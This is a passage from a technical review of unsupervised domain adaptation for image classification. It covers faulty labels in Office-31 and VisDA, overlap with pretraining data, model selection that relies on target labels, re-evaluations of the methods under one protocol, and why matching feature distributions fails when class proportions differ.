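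Even a perfect method could gain only 3.7 points from DSLR to Webcam and 0.9 from Webcam to DSLR, so nearly all of the average gain comes from the other four tasks. On those four, RSDA-MSTN gains 15.3 points on average and reaches about 86 percent accuracy, compared with 90.6 percent across all six. Including the easy pair in the average therefore overstates how accurate the methods are on the hard tasks and understates how much adaptation helps on them.

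The baseline is uncertain too. On the Amazon-to-DSLR task, Ringwald and Stiefelhagen's source-only ResNet-50 reached 81.8 percent accuracy, but Chaddad and colleagues quote a published figure of 68.9 percent for the same backbone. The 12.9-point difference is about as large as RSDA-MSTN's entire gain on the task.

Several recent methods start from CLIP, a network trained on images with their captions. CLIP can classify a picture "zero-shot", without any training on the benchmark, by comparing it with the class names. *C-DGPA* (2025) reports 91.8 percent on Office-31, 14.3 points above zero-shot CLIP, which therefore gets about 77.5 percent. That is slightly more than the 76.1 percent usually quoted for a ResNet-50 trained on the source images. *COSMO* (2026) reaches 93.0 percent, and transfers to Amazon remain harder than the others. *VT-DUDA* (2026) and *SPACE* (2026) still treat Office-31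 and VisDA as standard benchmarks.

### VisDA

VisDA has far more images but only 12 classes, including cars, horses, knives and plants. Its source domain has 152,397 renderings of simple 3D models without surface textures. The validation domain has 55,388 real images cropped from Microsoft COCO, and the test domain has crops from YouTube videos. Many papers use the validation domain, rather than the test domain, as their target. *VT-DUDA* describes accuracy on the validation domain as the standard measure, while *Geometric Moment Alignment for Domain Adaptation via Siegel Embeddings* uses it for tuning and reports results on the video crops.

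Reported accuracy has risen substantially. With a ResNet-101 backbone, *C-DGPA* lists MCD at 71.9 percent, MCC at 78.8 and SHOT, which adapts without access to the source images, at 82.9. C-DGPA reaches 86.6 with the same backbone and 90.2 with a vision transformer, a newer network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. *COSMO* reports 91.4 percent, averaged over classes.

Ringwald and Stiefelhagen trained networks on VisDA's real images with their labels and tested them on the same domain. ResNet-50 reached 94.7 percent accuracy and ResNet-101 reached 95.8 percent. The same networks reached at least 99.8 percent on the renderings, although that domain is almost three times as large, so neither network size nor the amount of data explains the lower accuracy on real images. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen blame wrong labels and poor images. They discuss the result in terms of how well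 a network can fit the domain, which suggests that they tested on the training images. If so, the accuracy ceiling on new images would be even lower.

COSMO's 91.4 percent is 4.4 points below the ResNet-101 ceiling, though the two numbers are not strictly comparable because COSMO averages over classes and starts from CLIP. Still, a new method has only a few points left to gain on VisDA, and some of those may depend on predicting labels that are wrong.

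### An audit of the images

Ringwald and Stiefelhagen chose to inspect Office-31 closely because it is popular. Seventy-eight percent of the 14 papers on unsupervised adaptation at CVPR 2020, a leading computer vision conference, reported results on it. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen found five kinds of fault in the dataset, mostly in the Amazon domain, and similar problems in VisDA.

| Fault | Office-31 | VisDA |
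|---|---|---|
| Wrong or useless images | A laptop labeled as a backpack, an icon for an extended warranty, 71 exact duplicates | Trucks labeled as cars, unrecognizable blurs |
| Several objects but one label | A picture dominated by a monitor and labeled as a computer | A horse in front of a car, labeled as a car |
| Class definitions that differ between domains | Only office chairs in DSLR and Webcam, many other seats in Amazon | Kitchen knives in the real images, also cleavers and axes in the renderings |
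| Uneven classes | From 7 to 100 images per class and domain | From 2,075 to 17,360 |
| Leakage between domains | Product pictures taken in real rooms | Colored renderings in a domain meant to be gray |

Wrong labels matter most in the target domain. A network can learn from a training set if most of its labels are right, but at test time a correct answer counts as an error whenever the label is wrong. Some of the cars that Jin and colleagues' source-only network classified as trucks may really have been trucks, since VisDA labels some trucks as cars. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen do not count how many.

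Some Office-31 classes are defined differently in different domains. A network trained on the DSLR pictures gets only office chairs as examples of desk chairs, but in the Amazon domain it has to put other seats in that class too. It is also trained on bicycle helmets and then tested on motorcycle helmets under the same label. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen regard this as a new class rather than a domain shift, and count it as a fault. By the definition that Santurkar and colleagues use for dogs, it is a subpopulation shift with unseen subclasses. Office-31 therefore already contained a little of the subpopulation shift it supposedly lacks, but an average over 31 classes could not show its effect.

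To measure the effect of the faults, Ringwald and Stiefelhagen replaced 834 of the 2,817 Amazon images with new product pictures from the same store. They left the DSLR and Webcam domains unchanged and called the result Refurbished Office-31. The faults were spread very unevenly across classes. They replaced 86.6 percent of the desktop computer images and 69.4 percent of the hole puncher images, but only 3 percent of the printer images and 2.1 percent of the calculator images. Many images labeled as desktop computers showed bare mainboards, and some labeled as hole punchers showed punch cards.

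### Accuracy before and after cleaning

Cleaning the labels raised every method's average. In the table, RSDA-DANN is DANN with the same additions as RSDA-MSTN, and SymNet is another adversarial method. CAN clusters the target images, then applies MMD within and between classes.

| Method | Original Office-31 | Refurbished | Change | Gain over source-only, original | Gain over source-only, refurbished |
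|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 79.8 | 83.2 | +3.4 | – | – |
| RSDA-DANN | 88.5 | 93.2 | +4.7 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| RSDA-MSTN | 90.6 | 94.9 | +4.3 | 10.8 | 11.7 |
| SymNet | 88.2 | 93.5 | +5.3 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| CAN | 90.1 | 94.8 | +4.7 | 10.3 | 11.6 |

The adaptation methods improved more than the baseline did, so the bad images had made the gain from adaptation look smaller than it was. This is the opposite of what we would expect if wrong labels had inflated the results on Office-31.

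Cleaning raised the methods' average gain over source-only training by only 0.9 to 1.9 points, and the source-only average varied by about 0.6 points between runs. The effect was larger on the two tasks with Amazon as the target, where the gains rose from between 10 and 14 points to between 15 and 19. When Amazon was the source, cleaning hardly helped and sometimes hurt. On the Amazon to Webcam task, for example, CAN's accuracy fell from 95.2 to 92.8 percent. This fits the idea that wrong labels do more damage in testing than in training.

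A little arithmetic shows why wrong test labels hide a gain. Suppose a share η of the target images carry labels that no sensible network would predict. A network with accuracy a on the other images then has a measured accuracy of

(1 − η) a,

and a true gain of g points between two networks shows up as (1 − η) g. From Webcam to Amazon, source-only accuracy was 63.9 percent with the original images and 74.1 with the cleaned ones, which corresponds to a factor of 0.86. RSDA-MSTN's gain with the cleaned images was 18.9 points. Multiplied by 0.86, that would be 16.3 points, but the gain with the original images was only 14.4.

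The remaining two points may arise because the adaptation methods also train on the faulty target images. A picture of a warranty icon has no correct class, yet RSDA-MSTN still has to give it a pseudo-label or align it with something. Cleaning removed such pictures from both the training and test data. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen did not separate these two effects, which would have required adapting to the original images and testing on the cleaned ones.

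Their cleaning went beyond correcting labels. They aimed to stay close to the original distribution, but they replaced every image affected by the faults, including a third of the desk chairs and a fifth of the bicycle helmets. If many of the replaced images showed the unfamiliar seats and motorcycle helmets, the refurbished task contains less subpopulation shift, and part of the improvement comes from the task being easier. There is therefore good evidence that faulty images hid some of the gain, but the effect of wrong labels alone can't be separated out.

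The label problem shows up in the class-by-class results from Webcam to Amazon. RSDA-MSTN originally classified 37 percent of the desktop computers correctly and misclassified 23 percent as monitors, which often appeared in the same picture. On the cleaned data, it classified 94 percent correctly, and its accuracy on punchers rose from 21 to 82 percent. Even after the cleaning, CAN still misclassified 37 percent of the staplers as punchers, which look similar.

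### Harder versions: Modern Office-31 and Adaptiope

After the labels were corrected, the best methods reached close to 95 percent accuracy on Office-31, so Ringwald and Stiefelhagen built two harder benchmarks. One of them, Modern Office-31, keeps the 31 classes, the webcam pictures and the cleaned Amazon domain, but replaces the DSLR pictures with 3,100 computer renderings. This removes the webcam and DSLR pair, which needed almost no adaptation.

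Average source-only accuracy drops to 46.1 percent on Modern Office-31, while CAN reaches 86.9. On the most extreme task, from renderings to webcam pictures, CAN raises accuracy from 8.0 percent to 89.7. Guessing among 31 classes would give about 3 percent, so the source-only network had learned almost nothing it could use on real pictures. These gains are far larger than those on the original Office-31. The methods were built for this kind of shift, in which the same sorts of object have a very different surface appearance. A baseline so close to guessing also leaves nearly the whole accuracy scale for improvement.

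Adaptiope is larger, with 123 classes in three domains. The product domain uses the main images of Amazon products, the real-life domain uses photographs from customer reviews, and the synthetic domain uses renderings of 615 3D models, five for each class. People checked and cropped the photographs so that each shows only one class. A network trained and tested on any one domain reaches at least 99 percent accuracy, so wrong labels can hardly limit the results.

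| Adaptiope task, ResNet-50 | Source-only | CAN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real life to product | 85.3 | 92.2 | 6.9 |
| Product to real life | 63.6 | 81.5 | 17.9 |
| Product to synthetic | 26.7 | 72.3 | 45.6 |
| Synthetic to real life | 2.0 | 60.7 | 58.7 |
| Average over all six tasks | 35.5 | 75.2 | 39.7 |

The four methods differ much more on Adaptiope than on Office-31. On the original Office-31, their average accuracies were within 2.4 points of each other, with RSDA-MSTN slightly ahead of CAN. On Adaptiope, they range from 60.2 to 75.2 percent, and CAN leads RSDA-MSTN by 11 points. A half-point lead on Office-31 is therefore a poor predictor of how methods will rank, even on another benchmark with product pictures and ordinary photographs. Adapting from Adaptiope's synthetic pictures to its real-life ones remained difficult even with a larger backbone, ResNet-101, with which CAN reached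 only 63.1 percent.

Adaptiope has exactly 100 images per class in every domain, and in this respect it is further from everyday use than the dataset it improves on. The balance makes the evaluation fair to each class but excludes label shift, so success on Adaptiope does not show how a method copes with unequal class proportions. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen point out that researchers can create an imbalance by removing images.

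### Classes shared with the pretraining data

Apart from the small networks in the early digits experiments, most of the networks so far began with a backbone pretrained on other data, usually ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Bousmalis and colleagues objected to this in 2016 and left Office-31 out of their experiments, partly because of its faulty labels. They noted that starting from ImageNet in effect adds another source domain. For example, a network that is supposed to learn about cars only from VisDA's gray renderings may already have learned about them from labeled photographs.

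In *Adapting Self-Supervised Vision Transformers by Probing Attention-Conditioned Masking Consistency*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2022) found that ImageNet-22K, the full version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, has direct counterparts for 61 of the 65 classes in Office-Home, all 40 in a widely used part of DomainNet, and all 12 in VisDA. They conclude that most evaluations with real photographs as the target do not truly test adaptation, because adaptation is supposed to start without labeled images from the target domain.

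High counts are to be expected with a list of 22,000 categories, which would include most everyday objects that anyone might choose for a benchmark. Prabhu and colleagues also did not count matches for Office-31, or for the 1,000-class version of ImageNet on which ResNet-50 backbones are usually trained. A shared category name is also weak evidence that two datasets contain similar images. For example, ImageNet's photographs of clocks are closer to Office-Home's photographs of clocks than to Office-Home's clip art.

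The pretraining overlap could make the measured gains larger or smaller, so it doesn't show that they are too large. The source-only baseline and the adapted model start from the same backbone, so features learned from cars in pretraining raise the accuracy of both. If the baseline benefits more, the gain shrinks. But if the backbone already places real and rendered cars near each other, the gain could grow, because a matching method is more likely to pair them correctly and a self-training method starts with better pseudo-labels.

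The same paper provides some evidence for this second possibility. Prabhu and colleagues replaced the usual backbones with MAE and DINO, both pretrained on ImageNet images without their labels. MAE had learned to fill in hidden parts of an image, and DINO to produce similar outputs for different crops of the same image.

| Backbone | Benchmark | Source-only | CDAN | SENTRY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
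| MAE | Office-Home | 59.4 | 59.5 | 65.5 |
| DINO | Office-Home | 65.7 | 58.2 | 69.5 |
| MAE | DomainNet | 70.1 | 67.7 | 80.5 |
| DINO | DomainNet | 76.0 | 58.2 | 80.4 |
| DINO | VisDA | 68.9 | 72.4 | 76.0 |

On Office-Home and DomainNet, CDAN lost accuracy in three of four cases, by as much as 17.8 points, and made no notable gain in the fourth. Zhang and colleagues had reported a gain of almost 20 points for CDAN on Office-Home with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's labels. The two experiments differ in the kind of network as well as in the use of pretraining labels. TVT, an adversarial method designed for vision transformers, allows a closer comparison. On Office-Home, it gained 5 points over source-only training with a backbone pretrained on labels (80.1 against 75.1 percent) and lost 2.4 with DINO (63.3 against 65.7). SENTRY, which relies on self-training, improved on source-only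 training in every row of the table.

Prabhu and colleagues suspected that CDAN failed because the classes were not initially aligned well enough across domains. To test this, they trained simple classifiers to tell groups of features apart, and took a high error as a sign that two groups lie close together. Their score is the error in separating images of the same class from different domains, minus the error in separating images of different classes, so a high score favors CDAN. The backbone pretrained on labels scored 8.5, DINO 5.9 and MAE 3.8. Across the Office-Home tasks, the score's correlation with CDAN's accuracy was 0.90 for MAE and 0.86 for DINO.

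So at least some of the gains from matching depended on the labels used to pretrain the backbone. The experiments do not show that the labels for the overlapping classes were responsible, since labels for other classes could also teach a network to group objects by kind. Testing this would require removing the overlapping classes from the labeled pretraining set and repeating the comparison. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen came somewhat closer to this test by avoiding ImageNet classes in Adaptiope where they could. CAN's gain of 39.7 points on Adaptiope suggests that large gains do not require complete overlap, although the dataset still contains all 31 classes of Office-31.

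### Images shared with the pretraining data

If the pretraining set contained the same pictures as a benchmark, that would be a more direct problem than containing other pictures of the same classes, such as cars. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) searched for such copies in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*. They used CLIP to turn each picture into a list of numbers and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They counted a pair as identical at 0.98 or more, and as nearly identical from 0.95 up to 0.98.

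Ramos and colleagues found copies in every dataset they examined. LAION, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP, contained identical or nearly identical copies of 4.59 percent of COCO's test images. This matters for VisDA because its real validation images are crops from COCO. But Ramos and colleagues did not test VisDA or Office-31, and a search for whole photographs does not measure how many of VisDA's crops a network has seen.

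Copies can affect accuracy considerably. An open version of CLIP correctly classified 67.7 percent of the ImageNet test images that have near-copies in LAION, compared with 54.8 percent of a random sample of the same size. Memory may not explain the whole difference, since pictures that many websites copy may also be easier to recognize. Because the copies were few, leaving them out lowered overall accuracy by only 0.6 points. This drop is small compared with the gains of 10 or 15 points on Office-31, but not compared with the fractions of a point that now separate the leading methods.

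Having a copy of a test image in the training set does not always help a model, because the two can have different labels. Ramos and colleagues also looked at 789 ImageNet test images with identical copies in ImageNet's own training set. The labels differed in 778 of these pairs, and a ResNet-50 classified only 29 percent of those test images correctly, apparently because it had memorized the training labels. It classified all 11 images with matching labels correctly.

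The effect of pretraining overlap on unsupervised adaptation depends on whether the labels leaked along with the images. An adaptation method already trains on the unlabeled target images, so it gains little from unlabeled copies in the pretraining set. The source-only baseline could benefit more, and the measured gain from adaptation would then be too small. Labeled copies expose both to target labels, which the unsupervised setting does not allow. CLIP is an intermediate case, because a web caption such as "red mountain bike" is not an official label but may name the same class.

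Neither kind of overlap proves that the gains on the older benchmarks are inflated. Class overlap alone would not explain a difference between these benchmarks and the geographic ones, since GeoNet's object classes also come from ImageNet. A backbone may have been pretrained on thousands of labeled photographs of mailboxes, with only a few from Asia.

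## Re-running the methods under one protocol

A published gain also depends on which trained network the researchers chose to report. Adaptation methods have hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the weight λ or the learning rate, and every training run yields many checkpoints, or saved versions of the network. Target accuracy can differ by tens of points across these settings and checkpoints. From 2021 on, several groups retrained the established methods on the old benchmarks with one backbone and one rule for choosing checkpoints, and found that most gains shrank and some disappeared.

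### Two routes to benchmark overfitting

Benchmark overfitting means a method does better on a benchmark than it would on fresh data of the same kind, because people used the benchmark's results to choose it. In UDA this can happen within a single paper through oracle selection, where researchers pick hyperparameters or checkpoints by their accuracy on the target labels, which a developer without those labels cannot do. It can also happen across a field even if nobody breaks a rule. If many groups try their ideas on Office-31 and publish whatever beats the previous best, some of the published methods will lead because they suit the quirks of its few thousand images.

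Oracle selection raises reported accuracy partly by finding networks that are better on the target, and partly by finding networks that score well on the test set by chance. Suppose 100 networks each have a true target accuracy of 70 percent, but the test set is small, so their measured accuracies vary independently around 70 percent with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest measured accuracy will be about 72.5 percent on average.

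Researchers can measure the effect of oracle selection by rerunning the same methods on the same data with a selection rule that needs no target labels. Overfitting by the field is harder to detect because it requires a new dataset with the same kind of shift. On a different kind of shift, a method could fail for reasons unrelated to overfitting. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen's cleaned Office-31 is fairly close to such a dataset because some of its images are new, and the gains persisted there. The gains were also large on Adaptiope, but the methods ranked differently. Overfitting to Office-31 may therefore explain small differences between methods, but probably not the overall gains.

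### What the published code did

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation: A Reality Check*, audited 49 papers that leading conferences accepted between 2015 and 2021, 35 of which had official code. In 30 cases the code selected networks using the full set of target labels, and in three more it used some of the labels or combined them with another score. Only 11 of the 35 papers named their selection method, and the code matched the named method in only two of those. Six papers named one of three selection methods designed to work without target labels, but the code for five of those six papers used the labels.

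Musgrave and colleagues also found that researchers rarely retrained the older methods they compared against. In papers from 2021, the best method's average lead over DANN reached 15.7 points on one Office-31 task and 20.3 on one Office-Home task.

### The old methods with equal tuning

Musgrave and colleagues then trained the methods from 20 papers, along with some simple baselines, on 19 tasks: MNIST to MNIST-M, the six in Office-31 and the twelve in Office-Home. They tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each method and task, then repeated the search with features from a different layer. They trained four more networks with the best settings and averaged the results. This part of the study still used oracle selection, so it isolates the effect of equal tuning. The accuracies are class averages on the 20% of target images held out of training.

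| Method | MNIST to MNIST-M | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 57.7 | 81.3 | 62.6 |
| Minimum entropy | 56.4 | 85.8 | 66.7 |
| MMD | 72.4 | 85.1 | 65.0 |
| DANN | 93.8 | 86.7 | 65.7 |
| CDAN | 88.1 | 85.3 | 66.0 |
| MCD | 94.3 | 84.3 | 61.9 |
| MCC | 63.1 | 87.9 | 69.8 |

Entropy minimization alone beat CDAN on both Office-31 and Office-Home. The best method's largest lead over source-only training on any one task was 16.4 points on Office-31 and 12.7 on Office-Home, compared with 26.5 and 32.5 in the 2021 papers. The largest leads over DANN fell to 5.6 and 7.9 points.

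Much of the drop in gains comes from a stronger source-only baseline. CDAN gained only 3.4 points on Office-Home in the later study, compared with 19.7 in Zhang and colleagues' results. Its accuracy is almost the same in both studies, but the source-only accuracy is 16.5 points higher in the later one. The two studies used different test images and averaged results differently, but Musgrave and colleagues found that these choices changed accuracy by less than 2 points. The older source-only network was probably poorly trained.

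Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. A fifth of the DSLR domain is about 100 pictures, so one picture changes accuracy there by about one percentage point. Musgrave and colleagues also concede that they used one optimizer and batch size throughout, which may have lowered some methods' accuracy.

### Choosing a network without target labels

A validator is a score used in place of target accuracy that needs no target labels. Validating on a few labeled target images would be simpler, but Kaichao You and colleagues argue in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) that training on those images often gives better results.

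The InfoMax validator uses only the network's predictions p on the target images. With H for entropy,

InfoMax = H(mean of p) − mean of H(p).

The second term is small when the network is confident about each image. The first is large when the network's predictions, taken together, spread over many classes, so this term penalizes a network that confidently gives every image the same label.

Deep embedded validation (DEV), proposed by You and colleagues, estimates the target loss from labeled source images. A domain classifier estimates how closely each held-out source image resembles the target images, and DEV averages the network's losses on the held-out images, giving more weight to those with the closest resemblance. A correction meant to reduce noise divides by the variance of the weights, so the score can become very large when the weights are nearly equal. Like other corrections for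 covariate shift, DEV cannot estimate the loss on target images unlike any in the source, such as the Dalmatians.

ClassAMI, a later validator, clusters the images by their features alone and measures how well the clusters agree with the predicted classes. If the features separate the classes well, each cluster should match one predicted class. But the score doesn't depend on which class name each cluster gets, so it doesn't drop when a network groups all the mailboxes in one cluster and labels them hydrants.

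In the 2021 study, Musgrave and colleagues used validators to choose the method as well as its settings and checkpoint. They first discarded any network whose source accuracy was below 98 percent of the source-only network's. On Office-31, the networks selected with InfoMax averaged 77.8 percent accuracy and those selected with DEV averaged 74.8, compared with 89.8 for oracle selection. On MNIST-M, InfoMax selection reached 54.1 percent and oracle selection 95.2. Networks selected with soft neighborhood density (SND) had 3.2 percent accuracy on every Office-31 task, no better than guessing. SND favors target features with many close neighbors, which a network can produce by mapping every image to the same point.

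The losses were smaller when the method was fixed in advance. With DEV, MCC lost 3.3 points on average and DANN lost 5.5, while with InfoMax, DANN lost 9.3. These losses are still mostly larger than the differences between methods. In the table above, MCC leads DANN by only 1.2 points on Office-31 and 4.1 on Office-Home.

### A million checkpoints

A year later, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) ranked validators on 1,000,000 checkpoints from ten methods with 100 settings each on 31 tasks, 12 of them from a part of DomainNet. It compared the checkpoint ranking from each of 35 validator versions with the ranking by target accuracy. It gave more weight to checkpoints near the top of either ranking, since a validator that orders everything correctly except its first choice is useless.

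For six of the ten methods, the best validator was accuracy on held-out source images. ClassAMI was best for three, including MCC. Even with its best validator, each method scored 1.7 to 6.3 points lower than with oracle selection. Averaging the results over the tasks in each dataset gives the following gains over source-only training, in points.

| Method and selection rule | Office-31 | Office-Home | DomainNet | MNIST to MNIST-M |
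|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC, oracle | 5.8 | 8.3 | 11.3 | 11.4 |
| MCC, ClassAMI | 2.0 | 5.2 | 10.6 | −7.7 |
| DANN, oracle | 4.7 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| DANN, source accuracy | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When checkpoints are selected by source accuracy, MCC keeps nearly all of its gain on DomainNet and more than half on Office-Home, which is good evidence that adaptation can work without target labels. DANN's gain almost vanishes, although its training produced better checkpoints than the ones selected. Training starts from the source-only network, which tends to have the highest source accuracy on DomainNet, so the validator selects that starting point. Six of the ten methods ended at source-only accuracy on DomainNet for this reason.

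A weakness of the pairings in the table is that Musgrave and colleagues matched each method with its validator using target accuracy on Office-31, Office-Home and DomainNet. On MNIST-M, which they left out of that choice, MCC with ClassAMI scored 7.7 points below the source-only network. The MNIST-M task uses a much smaller network, so other causes are possible, but the result is what one would expect if researchers can also overfit validators to benchmarks.

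Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, went further by splitting the target images into separate parts for adaptation, validation and testing. They ran six UDA methods with 15 validators on 21 domain shifts. The best validators worked better on target images that the network had not adapted to. V-measure, another score for the agreement between clusters and predictions, had the best average rank. Selecting MCC models by V-measure gave 69.7 percent, compared with 63.5 for source-only training and 72.4 for oracle selection, so it kept about 70 percent of the possible gain.

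Oracle selection, which chooses the checkpoint by target accuracy, also raised the source-only baseline from 63.5 to 65.6 percent in Ericsson and colleagues' experiments. A comparison that uses target labels for MCC but not for the baseline therefore overstates MCC's 8.9-point lead by about 2 points.

Ericsson and colleagues also found that 43 percent of MCC checkpoints beat the source-only network, compared with 25 percent for DANN and 15 percent for MCD. A developer who picked a DANN checkpoint at random would have about a three-in-four chance of gaining nothing or losing accuracy. They tried only ten hyperparameter settings per method, so a larger search might have raised the oracle figures somewhat.

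### Baselines that differ between codebases

In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) took the published code of several methods and switched off every adaptation loss. This left source-only training, which should have given the same accuracy in every codebase, but the accuracy varied considerably. The code for MDD had a deeper classifier, and the code for MCC had additional batch-normalization layers. CDAN's code averaged predictions over ten crops of each test image. AdaMatch, a self-training method, used stronger augmentation on the source images. Researchers who copy a baseline result from one codebase and run their own method in another could mistake the effect of any of these differences for a gain from adaptation.

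Kalluri and colleagues therefore rebuilt the methods in a single framework. Most earlier work on Office-Home and CUB200, a dataset of bird species, had adapted to the same target images it tested on, so they set aside 10 percent of the images for testing. On DomainNet's photographs-to-clip-art task, the best method raised accuracy by 20 percent relative to the baseline with a ResNet-50, but by only 7 percent with Swin, a newer vision transformer.

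They then varied the amount of unlabeled target data on DomainNet and VisDA. Removing 75 percent of it lowered most methods' accuracy by about 1 point. On the photographs-to-clip-art task, using all the labeled source images instead of half raised accuracy by about 9 points, while doubling the unlabeled target images raised it by less than half a point. They suggest that adversarial methods may gain little from more target data because the domain classifier's accuracy stops changing after about a quarter of the target images.

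Kalluri and colleagues see a conflict here with the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, in which more target data lower the bound on target error. There may be no real conflict, because the part of such a bound that depends on sample size shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. Once that part is small, extra images cannot lower the bound much further.

In UDA-Bench, Kalluri and colleagues kept the original papers' hyperparameters, many of which were probably chosen by oracle selection, and did not retune them for smaller target sets. They also stopped training at the checkpoint with the best test accuracy. UDA-Bench therefore equalizes the baselines but does not remove oracle selection.

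### Re-evaluations from 2024 to 2026

In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) extended the re-runs to text, tables and brain signals, and added 20 older methods that work on fixed features. They chose hyperparameters by nested cross-validation, tuning on inner splits of the data without target labels and testing on outer splits. They also trained source-only and target-supervised networks, so their accuracies can be converted into relative gains. The percentages below are approximate because the published accuracies have only two digits.

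| Method | MNIST and USPS | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 8% | −11% | −8% |
| DANN | 38% | 11% | 4% |
| MDD | 15% | 5% | −8% |
| MCC | 62% | 32% | 32% |

MDD gained 22 points on Office-Home in its original paper but does slightly worse than source-only training here. MCC again holds up best. The figures come from one outer split per task. Lalou and colleagues also chose each method's validator by its average target accuracy across all their real datasets, so even these results use a little target information. Across all their experiments, DEV and SND scores barely correlated with target accuracy. The best validator, with a correlation of 0.71, adapts from source to target, then adapts back using the predicted labels, and measures how many source labels it recovers. They did not use it for the neural networks because it requires training every network twice.

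Selection remains a problem in recent work on medical images. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) chose among ten adaptation methods for seven transfers between collections of brain scans or chest X-rays. Oracle selection reached 90.8 percent, and the best single validator reached 81.5 percent. They improved on the single validator by using each validator to pick a checkpoint from every method, averaging the predictions of those checkpoints, and selecting the checkpoint that agreed most with the average. This reached 84.5 percent, still more than 6 points below oracle selection.

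Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether a selection rule designed around some benchmarks still helps on others. The setting was domain generalization, where the developer has several source domains and no target images. Zaveri designed a rule with full knowledge of the target results on Office-Home and another dataset, froze it, and applied it to 14 target domains in two new datasets. The rule beat ordinary source validation by an average of 0.1 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.7 to +1.0, and did worse on nine of the 14 domains. The interval is too wide to rule out a small benefit. This design is still the right way to detect whether a field has overfit its benchmarks, but none of the UDA re-runs above applied it to the adaptation methods.

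Recent papers differ in which labels they use to tune and select models. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that all the methods in one of its comparisons used target labels to pick their best accuracy. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) calls model selection unresolved and tunes on a separate labeled validation set. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) tunes only on labeled source data. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) also avoids target labels, and adjusts DANN until the domain classifier is right about half the time.

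### Old datasets and new kinds of shift

The UDA re-runs on Office-31, Office-Home and digits all kept the datasets and changed the tuning, the baseline or the selection rule. They can measure the effect of oracle selection, but they provide little evidence about whether the field has come to favor methods that suit these particular images. They also include little change in class proportions and few unseen subclasses. Even among style shifts, performance does not carry over reliably. With equal tuning, DANN beat MCC by about 31 points on MNIST-M but lost to it by 4 on Office-Home. MCC's gain on Office-Home survives fair selection, but that gain and DANN's small one are both weak evidence of how the methods would perform on photographs from another continent.

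The validators can also become unreliable when the kind of shift changes. In a target set of 900 pictures of shops and 100 of monasteries, a classifier that is always confident and right has an average prediction of 0.9 for shop and 0.1 for monastery, which gives an InfoMax score of 0.33. A classifier that confidently labels 500 pictures as shops and 500 as monasteries gets at least 400 wrong but scores 0.69, so selecting by InfoMax would favor the worse classifier.

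## Why matching feature distributions fails when class proportions differ

The re-runs mostly used domains with similar class proportions, which suit distribution matching best. When the proportions differ, a network that matches the two feature distributions perfectly and classifies every source image correctly must misclassify some target images. Better tuning cannot solve this problem. It also complicates the theoretical case for matching, which researchers often base on a theorem about target error.

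### The bound behind distribution matching

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the theorem for problems with two classes. Take any family of classifiers, such as all networks of one design. For every classifier h in the family,

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d + λ.

The term εₛ(h) is the source error, which a developer can measure. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of the source images and some share of the target images. The divergence d is twice the largest gap between those two shares across all pairs of classifiers, and computing it takes only unlabeled images. The last term, λ, is the sum of source and target error for the best joint classifier, the one in the family that makes this sum smallest. Computing λ would require target labels.

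The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most ½ d. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which is at most a fraction εₛ(h) + εₛ(h*) of the images. Adding these terms gives the bound, because εₛ(h*) + εₜ(h*) is λ.

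This theory treats λ as a property of the problem. If λ is large, no classifier does well on both domains, and training on the source is hopeless. If λ is small, the source error and the divergence matter most, and DANN and the other matching methods reduce both. But they do so by changing the features, which can also change λ.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) show in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* how d, the divergence between the source and target domains, and λ, the lowest combined error a single classifier can reach on both, change once training has fixed the feature extractor. Only the final classifier can still vary, so the family of available classifiers is smaller. It contains fewer pairs that could disagree, so d falls or stays the same, and fewer candidates for the best joint classifier, so λ rises or stays the same. A developer can observe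 any fall in d but not any rise in λ.

### A 50/50 source and a 90/10 target

The network in the earlier example separates shops from monasteries perfectly in both domains, with 50 percent shops in the source and 90 percent in the target. It makes no errors, but its feature distributions still differ between the domains because the class proportions differ, and a matching method will alter the features to reduce that difference.

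If training removes that difference completely, the classifier labels the same share q of images as shops in both domains, since it works from the features alone. At least |q − 0.5| of its source predictions and |0.9 − q| of its target predictions must then be wrong. Whatever the value of q,

εₛ + εₜ ≥ |q − 0.5| + |0.9 − q| ≥ 0.4.

If the classifier still makes no source errors, q is 0.5 and it misclassifies at least 40 percent of the target examples. At that minimum, it mistakes four of every nine target shops for monasteries, and the terms of the bound change as follows.

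| | Source error | ½ d | λ | Bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before matching | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| After matching | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

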